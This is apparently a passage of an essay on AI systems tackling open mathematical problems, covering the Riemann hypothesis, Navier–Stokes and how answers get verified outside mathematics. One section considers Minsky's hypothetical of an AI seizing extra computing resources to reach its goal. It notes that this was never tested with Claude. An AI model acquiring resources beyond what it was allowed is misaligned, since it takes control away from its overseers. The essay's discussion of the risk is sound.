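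*Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected to an event at Caltech at which participants were to use $2 million of AI credits to work on open problems. Its signatories complained that companies claim the results while mathematicians verify and explain them without pay or credit. They described mathematicians as looking after a field once someone has extracted a result from it. The goal of answering every question on a list leaves out that work.

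### Minsky's problem with a person in charge

Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis without the seizure of resources that Minsky had imagined, but such problems can still use a lot of computing. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

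People were in charge in both cases. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents, and Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach that worked. Nobody tested whether Claude would try to take more computers if its only goal was to settle the hypothesis and it ran short of them. One success with a person choosing the direction is therefore weak evidence about an agent working alone, even on exactly Minsky's problem. Alpöge and Claude also went beyond the original question by proving a more general hypothesis, and Alpöge expected to prove another with more time.

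### Sciences without a proof checker

Mathematics is close to the best case for a finite list of questions. People can state a problem exactly, a computer can check a proposed proof, and the result stays proved. No program can settle a claim about a drug or a distant galaxy this way. A proof checker like Lean could confirm that a prediction follows from a theory, but not that the theory is true or that someone has thought of every alternative. Even a careful measurement can leave a question open, as the muon experiment did when the theoretical prediction changed.

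Mathematicians could verify the Riemann proof in a day, so most of the remaining work was to understand it. If AI systems began to answer a list of biological questions as quickly as they answered mathematical ones in 2026, biologists would first have trouble verifying the answers, because they would need new experiments to find out which were right. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking with people in other sciences, recognises the same pursuit of understanding in biology. But he says the intuition for setting up a new experiment feels like witchcraft to him. Checking a biological answer takes that intuition as well as laboratory time.

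Understanding may matter less in some empirical work than in mathematics. A doctor can use a vaccine before anyone fully knows why it works, and biologists use AlphaFold's protein shapes although it doesn't explain how proteins fold. A finite list of questions could therefore suit practical work better than mathematics, provided someone can test the answers. If AI produced a hundred plausible answers about a disease, a laboratory with time to test only five would still have to choose which ones to test.
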